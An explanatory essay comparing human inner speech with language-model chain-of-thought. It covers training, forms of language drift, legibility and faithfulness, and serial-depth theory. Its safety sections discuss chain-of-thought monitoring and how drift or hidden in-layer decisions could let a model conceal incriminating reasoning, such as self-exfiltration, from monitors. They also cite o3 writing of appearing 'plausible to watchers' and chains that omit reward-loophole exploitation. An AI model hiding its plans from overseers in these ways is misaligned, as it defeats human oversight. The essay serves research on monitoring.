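# Where human inner speech fails as an analogy for chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

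## Inner speech, chain of thought and drift

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Inner speech is the silent talk to oneself in words that people report and psychologists study. In both, the words come before the answer and have no obvious audience. If a chain of thought behaves like inner speech, practice may make it shorter and more private, but it should stay recognisably similar to the language it came from. Otherwise, training could push the text into forms that human thought does not take. Drift is this movement away from ordinary human language during training.

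### Inner speech and how researchers sample it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines inner speech as a mental phenomenon that the thinker can often introspect and that is "keyed to" a natural language, meaning one that people learn, such as English or American Sign Language. The definition leaves open whether inner speech is thought or only expresses or aids it. Talking to oneself aloud is called private speech. Preschool children often do this while working on something hard, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

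Nobody can hear another person's inner speech, so psychologists depend on reports, and how they collect them matters a great deal. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments, usually about six times a day. At each beep they note whatever was in their experience just before it, and within 24 hours they go through the notes with an interviewer. They repeat this over several days because beginners report their experience poorly. A typical newcomer reports "saying to myself that" something was so, but turns out to have no words to report when the interviewer asks for them.

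In a study of 30 students with about ten samples each, inner speech occurred in 26% of samples, but individual students ranged from 0% to 75%, and five had none in any of their samples. Another of Hurlburt's participants was talking silently in 17 of 18 samples. Ten samples are weak evidence that someone has no inner speech, because a person who uses it a fifth of the time would still have about an 11% chance of showing none in ten independent samples. According to the Open Encyclopedia entry, some people probably have no inner speech, but current methods are probably too weak to identify them.

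Other methods give higher numbers. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review *Inner Speech* (2015) describes an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire at each beep. They reported an interior monologue in roughly three quarters of samples, compared with 20–25% for Hurlburt's method. Hurlburt's group blames untrained reporting for the gap. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, dispute the group's later comparison of questionnaires with beeper sampling. The average is therefore unsettled, but people differ widely whichever method is used.

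People also differ in the form of their inner speech. Hurlburt and colleagues find that it usually comes in whole sentences, "but by no means always". One participant, driving past a restaurant she had not noticed before, said only "Thai food!" to herself. This is condensed inner speech, which leaves out what the thinker already knows. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky made this shortening central to his theory. In *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, a smartphone study, 51 people rated their inner speech at random moments, and their average condensation scores ranged from 5 to 28.75 out of a possible 30. These scores correlated fairly well (0.69) with how the same people had described their inner speech in general beforehand, so condensation looks like a fairly stable habit.

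Inner speech sometimes means nothing to the person producing it. One of Hurlburt's participants was silently repeating a phrase from his astronomy notes purely as sound. Another was saying "37" and had no idea what it referred to. These cases show that human inner speech, like a model's chain of thought, can depart from tidy, meaningful sentences.

### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its vocabulary is fixed; the small research model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and appends it to the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. This loop produces both the chain of thought and the answer, which are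 distinguished only by their position and by markers that show where the reasoning stops.

Each token of the chain becomes part of the input for every later token. If a model has written that the notebooks cost 12 dollars, it can use that number from the text when it adds up the bill. Researchers with access to the model can also read the full text, whereas beeper sampling cannot give them a full transcript of a person's inner speech. But the text alone does not establish how the words affected the model's answer.

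### Three stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage, uses a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whichever token actually came next. The resulting base model continues text in the manner of its sources. It can already produce something like worked solutions, because people have written down many of them.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce chosen examples, including their chains of thought. For a question $x$, chain of thought $z$ and answer $y$, training raises the probability $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ that the model produces the example's chain and answer together. Every token of the example's reasoning therefore counts, and the model gets no credit for reaching the right answer in different wording.

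Reinforcement learning changes what counts. The model writes its own attempts, and a reward depends on how each one ends: whether the number is right, or whether the program passes its tests. In the pure case, an outcome reward, training pushes up only the probability of a correct answer,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

The sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. A chain's wording affects the sum only through the answer the chain leads to.

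The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a well-known demonstration in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question its model R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and a set of rules scored them for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Training then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 are correctly formatted. Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely, including any odd phrases between the useful steps. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

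Unusually, R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek restored this stage for its successor, R1, using thousands of examples that read like a person thinking in conversation. The fully open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was also fine-tuned on long thinking texts before reinforcement learning, with a stage in between that trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. The order matters for drift because human wording shapes the model directly in the early stages, but may persist during reinforcement learning only because the model learned it earlier.

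### Four forms of drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give drift an exact definition. Let $P$ be the distribution of what people would write in reply to a question. The drift of a model $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The definition averages the logarithm of a ratio, the probability people give a chain and answer divided by the probability the model gives them. The average is taken over the texts people would produce for each question, and then over questions. The result is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model gives human-like text lower probability. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nobody can compute $P$, so the definition is useful for proofs, but experiments need a substitute. The definition also combines every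 kind of departure from human writing into a single number. The example of a sum shows how different these kinds are.

Sarah buys three notebooks at 4 dollars each and two pens at 2 dollars each. How much does she spend? A chain of thought for this might read:

- In full sentences: "Three notebooks at 4 dollars each cost 12 dollars. Two pens at 2 dollars each cost 4 dollars. Together that is 16 dollars."
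- In clipped notes: "3×4=12. 2×2=4. 16."
- As unreadable text: "Notebook vantage 12 parted. Pens overshadow overshadow illusions 4. 16."

The third version is invented, though its odd words come from real transcripts.

The clipped notes are an example of shortening. A reader who has seen the question loses almost nothing, because they can still trace each number to its place in the problem. Models can write this way without being trained to. *Chain of Draft* (Xu et al., 2025) asked them for terse notes like the shorthand people use when they work something out. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (2025) recounts that a limit of five words per step cut the token count to 7.6% of a normal chain of thought, with comparable accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense problems. On longer problems a reader can lose more, since a dropped step may be the one that explained a choice.

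Semantic drift, in which words change meaning, is harder to spot. A model might write "The notebook is 12. The notebook is 16" after coming to use "notebook" for the running total. The grammar is perfect and the answer is right, but a reader who takes the words literally would conclude that a notebook costs 16 dollars. Sullivan and Koller found a mild case in a small model they had trained with outcome rewards, which wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem concerned the cost of grooming the dog. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), gives another example from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which wrote of wanting to "appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might read its reasoning. One commenter objected that this is an ordinary use of "watchers". The disagreement over such a small shift suggests how gradual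 semantic drift can be.

A chain of thought that mixes languages might read "3 notebooks cost 12, 笔 cost 4, 一共 16", where 笔 means "pen" and 一共 means "in total". R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in this way. The words keep their dictionary meanings, so a bilingual reader or a translation program can recover everything. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a later post by 1a3orn, cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in which 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, often as sensible substitutes for words in English sentences. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is always drift in their sense, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

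Repeated nonsense can't be decoded with a dictionary, and it may not contain a message at all. The o3 transcripts that 1a3orn collected include "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", followed by more than ten repetitions of a few of the same words. The same model can also show one form without the other. A researcher who had worked on the o3 transcripts reported, in the comments on the later post, that before its safety training o3 showed marked semantic drift without the extreme repetition.

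### Legibility and faithfulness

All four forms can reduce legibility, which is how well an outside reader, human or machine, can follow a chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller use legibility as a proxy for drift. They cut each chain off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three other models guess the final answer from the partial chain without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong, so the test measures whether an outside reader can tell which answer the text is leading to.

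A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, which is separate from whether a reader can follow it. Suppose the question about Sarah came with a note saying a friend's answer was 16 dollars, and the model took its answer from the note, then wrote out the sum in full sentences. The chain would be legible and its arithmetic correct, but it would not be faithful. A chain in clipped private notation could be hard to follow and still be what the model used to reach its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists failures that earlier researchers have found in readable text. Some chains leave out an influence on the answer, some justify a decision after the fact, and some omit that the model exploited a loophole in its reward.

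Because faithfulness is hard to measure from the outside, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility together with coverage, meaning whether the text contains the reasoning a reader needs to arrive at the output. A chain that reads only "16" is legible but has no coverage. Anwar and colleagues had a language model grade both qualities from 0 to 4 and took the geometric mean (the square root of their product), so a chain scoring 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage gets 2. When they trained an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, its average on a set of graduate-level science questions fell modestly, from 3.794 to 3.480. Even a perfect 4 would not establish faithfulness, because a complete and convincing derivation written after the model had reached its answer would also earn that score.

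The distinction fits what readers see in practice. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and another reasoning model, QwQ, often produced nonsensical phrases and random words in the chain, then gave a perfectly coherent final response. Someone who read only the response could not have told that the reasoning was illegible.

Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought, often with automated monitors, to catch a model that is planning to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this opportunity fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Drift can make this check impossible, or leave readers confident that they understand words whose meanings have changed.

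### Three proposed differences

Whether human inner speech is a good guide to how chain of thought drifts depends on three proposed differences. A language model must pass long serial computations through the text it writes, but a person can go on thinking without words. Outcome rewards strengthen whatever wording came before a correct answer, and no comparable score shapes a person's inner speech. A model's chain of thought began as imitation of human writing, while a person's inner speech, on Vygotsky's account, grew out of conversation. Each difference matters here if it makes drift faster, slower or harder to reverse than in human thought.

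## The case that the comparison holds

One defence of the comparison does not depend on models learning the way people do. In both inner speech and chain-of-thought reasoning, the speaker is also the one who uses the words, and this may change language in similar ways in people and models. Lev Vygotsky worked out what those changes are in the early 1930s, largely by listening to children.

### From talking aloud to talking silently

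In *Thinking and Speech* (1934, also translated as *Thought and Language*), Vygotsky begins with talk between people. Small children first talk with other people, then start to talk aloud to nobody in particular while playing or drawing, a habit that mostly stops by about age seven. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had already described this private speech. He thought it showed that young children cannot yet take a listener's point of view and that it dies out as they learn to, while Vygotsky thought it becomes silent inner speech.

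Vygotsky's main reason was a pattern that Piaget's account struggles to explain. Between the ages of three and seven, private speech falls towards nothing, but what remains gets harder for others to follow. At three it sounds much like ordinary conversation, and by seven it differs in almost every respect. If children were just outgrowing a social failing, the last of their private speech should be the easiest to understand. Vygotsky compared the change to a child's switch from counting on her fingers to counting in her head.

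Vygotsky also ran three series of experiments, measuring private speech as a share of everything a child said. In the first, he put children among others who were deaf or spoke a different language, so they could no longer assume anyone understood them. Private speech disappeared in most cases and fell by a factor of eight on average in the rest. Leaving a child alone or with strangers cut it by a factor of about six. Making it hard for children to hear themselves, for instance by having an orchestra play, cut it by a factor of 5.4. On Piaget's view, a child with no audience to adapt to should have produced more private speech. Vygotsky concluded that private speech grows out of conversation and has not yet fully separated from it.

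The most useful part of the theory for understanding language models is its claim that inner speech develops from language meant for other people. A chain of thought has a similar origin, because models learn its wording from text that people mostly wrote for readers.

### What drops out

Speakers drop the subject of a sentence, in Vygotsky's terms, when their listeners already have it in mind, and keep the predicate, which carries the new information. People waiting for the B tram say "It's coming", or just "B", and someone offered a glass of tea doesn't reply, "No, I do not want a glass of tea." Vygotsky's most extreme example is from *Anna Karenina*. In a scene Tolstoy took from his own courtship, Levin and Kitty hold a conversation by chalking only the first letters of words. She writes "I, c, n, a, o, t" for "I could not answer otherwise then", and he understands.

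People talking to themselves are always in this position, because they know what they are thinking about and never need to name it. Writers, by contrast, have to spell everything out because the reader is somewhere else. In the example of Sarah's shopping, "3×4=12" is a predicate with its subject left out, since the question has already mentioned the notebooks.

Inner speech may be much shorter than the same thought written out. *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines*, a set of slides by Gaskin comparing children's self-talk with chain of thought, cites Korba's 1990 estimate that inner speech would come to about 4,000 words a minute if written out in full. People talk aloud at roughly 150 words a minute, so a minute of inner speech would take nearly half an hour to say. Speed might explain a little of this gap. *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*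 (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) found that even fully worded inner speech is faster than speech aloud, though the participants timed themselves. But if people talked silently twice as fast as they talk aloud, each inner word would still stand for about 13 written ones.

The estimate depends on how fully someone writes a thought out, and some of the 4,000 words may describe thinking that was never in words. If so, the number partly measures how much people think without language, which is one of the proposed differences between people and models.

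Vygotsky also thought that words in inner speech change their meaning. He illustrated this with the title of Gogol's novel *Dead Souls*. At first the phrase refers to dead serfs whose names are still on the official lists, which lets landowners buy and sell them. By the end it also covers the living characters, who are spiritually dead. A word in inner speech similarly takes on meaning from its context, until only the speaker knows what it means. Vygotsky called such meanings "untranslatable into the language of external speech", though he also wrote that a speaker can convey them by expanding one word into many. His theory therefore includes a human form of semantic drift, and anyone who uses the theory to argue that chains of thought will stay easy to read omits this.

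### How well the account stands up

In a 2022 paper on the nature of inner speech, the philosopher Gregory examined the evidence behind Vygotsky's claims and found it thin. Vygotsky wrote that an adult solving a problem aloud sounds strikingly like a child's private speech, and he credited an experiment by the behaviourist John B. Watson. The two passages he most likely had in mind, both in Watson's 1919 textbook, contain no such experiment. In one, Watson observes that some adults move their lips when they read or think. In the other, he guesses that silent speech, like any practised skill, takes so many short cuts that a recording of it might be unrecognisable.

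Vygotsky's own evidence that private speech helps children solve problems is also hard to check. The paper he cites is little more than a page long and does not give the children's ages. He also relies heavily on two anecdotes. In one, a boy of five and a half broke his pencil while drawing a streetcar, muttered "It's broken", and went on to paint a streetcar that had been in an accident. Vygotsky was dying of tuberculosis as he wrote the book, which explains the poor referencing.

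Later researchers have supplied much of this evidence, as Gregory accepts. Winsler and Naglieri concluded in 2003 that private speech peaks at around four to six and then gives way to whispers, muttering and finally silence. In their own study of 5- to 17-year-olds, whispering and muttering rose from 13.4% at age five to 28.2% at age nine before declining. Gaskin cites a 1978 study by Hewes and Evans in which harder tasks increased the share of private speech, as one would expect if children use it to think. The review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough also finds that recent research largely supports this point, though it adds that children talk to themselves for other reasons, such as pretend play and language practice.

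Gregory separately objects that inner speech could replace private speech without being a silent form of it. Inner speech might be imagined speech, which would be no more a kind of speaking than imagining a swim is a kind of swimming, and Vygotsky's observations would fit that equally well. This matters a lot to philosophers but barely weakens the comparison with models, since the words could get shorter either way. It does suggest that a chain of thought, which is produced as text, may have more in common with a child talking aloud than with an adult thinking silently.

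A bigger problem is Vygotsky's claim that inner speech consists entirely of predicates. Hurlburt's trained participants mostly reported whole sentences. In a questionnaire study that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, only 36.1% of responses indicated any experience of condensed inner speech, compared with 77.2% for back-and-forth, conversational inner speech. A defender could reply that people are bad at noticing nearly wordless fragments, but that would be hard to show. Fernyhough proposes a more flexible version of the theory, in which inner speech is condensed by default and expands into something closer to conversation under stress or mental effort. The evidence fits an ability to condense inner speech much better than it fits Vygotsky's absolute rule.

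### Language models as inner speech

AI researchers first borrowed the idea of inner speech to get models to act. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as searches. They likened the written reasoning to inner speech. The same year, Huang and colleagues at Google published a robot system named Inner Monologue.

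Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes how the robot system Inner Monologue worked. A person asked the robot to move every block into a bowl of a different colour. A vision model added a sentence to the shared text giving the blocks' locations. The language model then wrote down a goal, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, and a first step. After the robot tried that step, another component added whether it had succeeded, and the loop began again. When the researchers made one block too heavy to lift and this component recorded the failure in the text, the language model proposed finding a lighter block.

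The philosopher Buckner builds a larger proposal on such systems. He argues that a language model by itself is a poor candidate for a mind because it lacks, among other things, stable goals and a lasting memory of its own past. He proposes that it could instead serve as inner speech in a system with separate components for perception, memory and imagination. Many children learn to tie their shoes with a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and directs their attention to the right loop. A language model's output could do the same for the other components. It arrives one token at a time, includes words for goals and causes, and is readable by every component.

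This is good evidence that running text can coordinate a machine's behaviour, which is the function Vygotsky attributed to private speech. It is weaker evidence that the text will stay in ordinary language. The text in Inner Monologue had several readers, including people, and would have stopped working if the language model had started using a private code. Inner Monologue also used ready-made models with little further training, so their wording had little opportunity to drift. Neither condition holds for a model trained for months on a chain of thought that only it needs to read.

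### Personal notes and "math math math"

More recent comparisons are about the wording. Bronson Schoen, the researcher who described o3's reasoning from before its safety training, likens it to notes typed quickly on a phone, in a shorthand that has evolved over time and other people probably couldn't read. Schoen contrasts this with a new alien language.

Notes are a better match for a chain of thought than silent speech. They are written down, their author reads them back, and they leave out whatever the author expects to remember. But people may return to their notes a month later having forgotten the context, which gives them one reason to write clearly. A model normally has the question and its earlier reasoning in its input while it works, so its chain of thought doesn't need to be as explicit. If the comparison is right, chains of thought could become more condensed than most people's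 notes.

Schoen does not find the comparison reassuring. Schoen expects training on outcomes to produce considerable semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it, and thinks text can remain a kind of English while becoming useless as evidence of what a model is planning. People who expect chains of thought to stay legible and people who expect them to drift can both appeal to human shorthand.

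Even the repeated words may have a human counterpart. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology of strange chains of thought, Adele Lopez reports silently chanting "math math math" when trying to think about mathematics, which seems to bring on the right frame of mind. Another commenter recognised the habit. Lopez suggests that models might learn to use certain tokens in the same way. This is plausible because, as Gaskin points out, models can steer their own attention through the words they produce.

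Two people's introspection is weak evidence, however, and the parallel is loose. "Math" names the frame of mind that Lopez wants to enter, but it is much less clear what "marinade" or "overshadow" would name. 1a3orn also reports the opposite of what Vygotsky's theory would suggest, thinking almost entirely in terms that make sense to others and treating a slide into private terms as a sign of muddled thought.

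### What the analogy predicts

If Vygotsky's account applies to language models, text written for a single reader should get shorter but remain based on the language it came from, and its author should be able to expand it on request. The text's drift from that language would then be limited and mostly reversible.

The shortening is the easiest similarity to test. If text shrinks because its reader already knows the subject, words that repeat the question should disappear first and new results should remain. Researchers could track which words a model drops during training, then give the remaining text to two outside readers, only one of whom has seen the question. If the analogy holds, that reader should understand the text much better. A drop in length alone would prove little, because developers often penalise long chains directly. DeepSeek did so with its V3.2 model, which often writes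 in shorthand.

The analogy gives no clear prediction about harder problems. Vygotsky found that children's private speech was most abbreviated when they were using it to work through a difficulty, whereas Fernyhough expects difficulty to bring back fuller speech.

Testing whether a private usage keeps its roots requires a record of how it developed. Watson had argued that the short cuts in a person's silent speech would make no sense to anyone who had not followed them from the beginning. Nobody can follow an adult's inner speech that way, but a developer can save copies of a model throughout training and trace a word from one copy to the next. A meaning that moved in small, explicable steps, as "dead souls" does, would support the analogy. A word that suddenly took on an unrelated use would count against it, as would one that spread without serving any function. It is hard to decide how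 far a word can move before it has lost its roots. Vygotsky thought that words in inner speech could stretch their meaning "almost without limit", so a defender could fit nearly any change in meaning into his theory.

A sharper test is whether the shorthand can be expanded on request. The person who said "B" at the tram stop can produce the whole sentence if asked. According to Gregory, Vygotsky reported that older children who had gone quiet over a problem could say what they had been thinking, and that it sounded like a younger child thinking aloud, although this comes from the same poorly documented experiments. A model can also rewrite its shorthand in full sentences, but it might invent a plausible explanation. Researchers can check for this in a model, but not in a person, by replacing the original chain with the expanded one, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether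 it reaches the same answer. The check is informative only on problems the model fails without a chain of thought, because it could answer others correctly whatever the expansion contained.

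## The case that the chain of thought is working memory

Language models can solve some problems only by writing out intermediate steps. Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer, which can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step computation per token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model read it back and continue from there, so it can do more steps in total. People also use inner speech to keep track of a problem, but it is much less clear that they need to.

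### How writing adds serial depth

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers. At each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the next list from the activations of that token and all earlier ones. If $h_i^{\ell}$ stands for the activations of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and the model has $L$ layers, then

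$$h_i^{\ell} = f_{\ell}\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell-1}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, \ldots, L.$$

Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. In the standard setup that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyse in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, each new step can use the stored activations of every previous token, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to think that a model forgets everything except the words it has written. But the output of layer 20 at an earlier token can enter a later token's computation only at layer 21 or above. However long the input is, no path through the network has more than $L$ layers in a row.

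Writing a token avoids this limit. The last layer determines the token, which then enters the first layer at the next position. This is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, as Korbak and colleagues illustrate with a diagram. After $T$ written tokens, the longest path is about $L(T+1)$ layers, up from $L$.

Each token can carry only a little information back to the model's early layers. With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, the limit is 16.6 bits per token, while the activations at a single layer of a large model contain thousands of numbers. The text only has to hold what needs to go through the early layers again, because much of what the model has worked out stays available in the stored activations.

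A shell game shows how a chain of thought can serve as working memory. A ball starts under the first of five cups, and the model must track it as the cups at positions 1 and 3 are swapped, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 2. If the model writes the ball's position after each swap ("3, 4, 4, 2"), it only has to combine the last position with the next swap, so it can follow a list of any length.

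A model that answers at once has to process all the swaps within its layers. If it applied one swap per layer, a model with four layers could follow four swaps. It could follow more by combining neighbouring items in pairs, then combining the pairs, so that each layer doubles the number of items covered. Four layers can then combine 16 items, which are the starting position and 15 swaps. In this simplified picture, the model cannot follow 60 swaps at once. If it can write down the position after every 15 swaps and continue from there, it needs to write only four numbers.

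Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a similar task, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. With one, even shallow models could do the task. The chains might have helped just by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers also trained models to predict the same intermediate results but not read them back in. These models did worse than those with a chain of thought on all three tasks that theorists believe to be serial.

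What the model writes must also depend on the result. In an earlier experiment, researchers prompted a model to write only dots, one for each token in a normal solution, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues explain this by the same mechanism: the dots carry no result back to the first layer.

### What the theorems assume

The formal results compare transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, some of which take a majority vote of their inputs. In NC¹, the depth of the circuits can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is in P.

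A transformer without a chain of thought has a fixed depth, and earlier work had placed its standard theoretical version in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of intermediate tokens it may write.

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve | Assumption needed for a gain over no writing |
|---|---|---|
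| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | – |
| About $\log n$ | At most what a computer can solve with logarithmic memory | No problem known where this helps |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P | TC⁰ ≠ P |

Their constructions use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which one token draws on others) and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. Feng and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably couldn't solve otherwise, a conclusion that also depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer writing $T$ tokens can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. Under the same assumption, they show that no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-object task for lists of every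 length without writing. That task is among the hardest in NC¹, so a fixed-depth solution would put the whole class in TC⁰.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, lists even TC⁰ = P as an open question, and *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still treats TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture. Theorists are a long way from a proof. According to *Topology inside NC$^1$* (2026), they can't yet rule out that some circuits weaker than those of TC⁰ could solve every problem solvable in exponential time.

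Most theorists believe the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but no one has proved it, and this autumn's wave of AI-generated proofs has not changed that. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from an unreleased OpenAI model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none settles whether the two classes differ. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not give a technique for separating the traditional classes.

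Part of the advantage of writing out steps has been proven. Li and colleagues show that if every number inside the network has a fixed number of bits, as it does on real hardware, a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class whose circuits lack majority gates and which is provably smaller than TC⁰. Such a model can't tell, for inputs of every length, whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With enough written steps, it can solve any problem in P.

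Chen, Peng and Wu also avoided unproved assumptions in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). They studied tasks that apply one function after another, each to the previous result. In the form given by *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), an $L$-layer model with $H$ attention heads of dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision can't carry out such a sequence on a prompt of $n$ tokens if

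$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

The result is guaranteed only for extremely long prompts. For a one-layer model with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16 bits of precision, the left side is 65,536, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least $2^{256}$ tokens, more than $10^{77}$. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* therefore warns that nobody knows whether this bottleneck affects ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts have at most a few thousand tokens.

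The cup example needs a similar caution, because the theorem doesn't make the task impossible for a large model at any realistic length. The pairing method doubles its reach with each layer, so about 18 layers could in principle cover a quarter of a million swaps, and large models have more layers than that. A real model may never learn the method, though. Tasks with no known shortcut make a better case that the chain of thought is necessary. Li and colleagues tested one such task, in which the model squares a number repeatedly and keeps only the remainder after a division each time.

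### From serial depth to safety

Korbak and colleagues use the point about depth to argue for monitoring. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's control, would probably require planning. Planning requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for later use. In a transformer, a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. So a model attempting something hard and dangerous must write down part of its reasoning, and a monitor may be able to catch the attempt.

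They distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's habit of thinking out loud even when it doesn't need to. Necessity gives much stronger assurance, because a model could lose a habit through training or suppress it on purpose. They admit that in many reported cases where a monitor caught misbehaviour, it is unclear whether necessity or propensity was responsible.

The argument has two parts with very different support. The first is that hard tasks force a transformer to use the chain of thought as working memory, which the theorems support, at least for long enough problems. The second is that people can understand the text "by default", which is an observation about current models. Korbak and colleagues attribute this readability to habits learned in pretraining, and acknowledge that a model could come to use tokens with completely different meanings.

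The hard part of a task is also not always the incriminating part. Working out how to break into a computer network may take thousands of steps, but deciding to do it may take very few. A model could make that decision within its layers and write down only the technical work, which might look like an authorised security test. Korbak and colleagues accept that the incriminating reasoning may stay hidden even on hard tasks, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

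In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring how much unseen computation a model could do by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can perform without an interpretable step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that, for a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers if the chain of thought counts as interpretable.

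That condition can change the result greatly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that refines a whole stretch of text over repeated passes. For the ordinary model it resembles, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the calculation gives an upper limit of 21,235 operations in a row. If people can interpret what DiffusionGemma carries from one pass to the next, its limit is 23,571, about 1.1 times Gemma 4's. If they can't, its limit is 608,016, nearly 29 times Gemma 4's.

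Drift can have the same effect on an ordinary transformer without changing its design. If nobody can decode a chain of 10,000 tokens, the hidden computation runs through the whole chain, and the opaque depth grows up to about 10,000-fold. Looped models, which run their activations through the same layers several times, gain opaque depth more directly.

### What people can do without inner speech

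In *Inner Speech and 'Pure' Thought*, the philosopher Kompa (2023) argues that talking silently is sometimes itself a way of thinking, not only a commentary on thinking that happens elsewhere. If it were only commentary, people should be able to lose it with little effect. Experiments support a position between these two views.

*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. But they were just as good at switching between tasks, and the categories of pictured objects affected both groups' visual judgements similarly. On these tests, having little inner speech mainly hurt performance where the words themselves mattered.

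The groups were based on a questionnaire, though, and someone with a low score may still have inner speech. Kompa defines inner speaking by its use of the brain's speech production system, so by that definition people could have inner speech without noticing it. People who report very little inner speech may also have developed other methods over their lifetimes.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by blocking inner speech for a few minutes. They ask people to repeat a word or a simple sequence aloud while doing another task, which makes it hard to talk silently. Comparing this with a second task that doesn't involve speech, such as tapping a foot, shows how much of the effect comes from doing two things at once. Emerson and Miyake used this method in four experiments published in 2003. When people alternated between kinds of arithmetic problem, talking slowed each switch much more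 than tapping did. People seemed to need inner speech most when nothing in front of them showed which operation came next.

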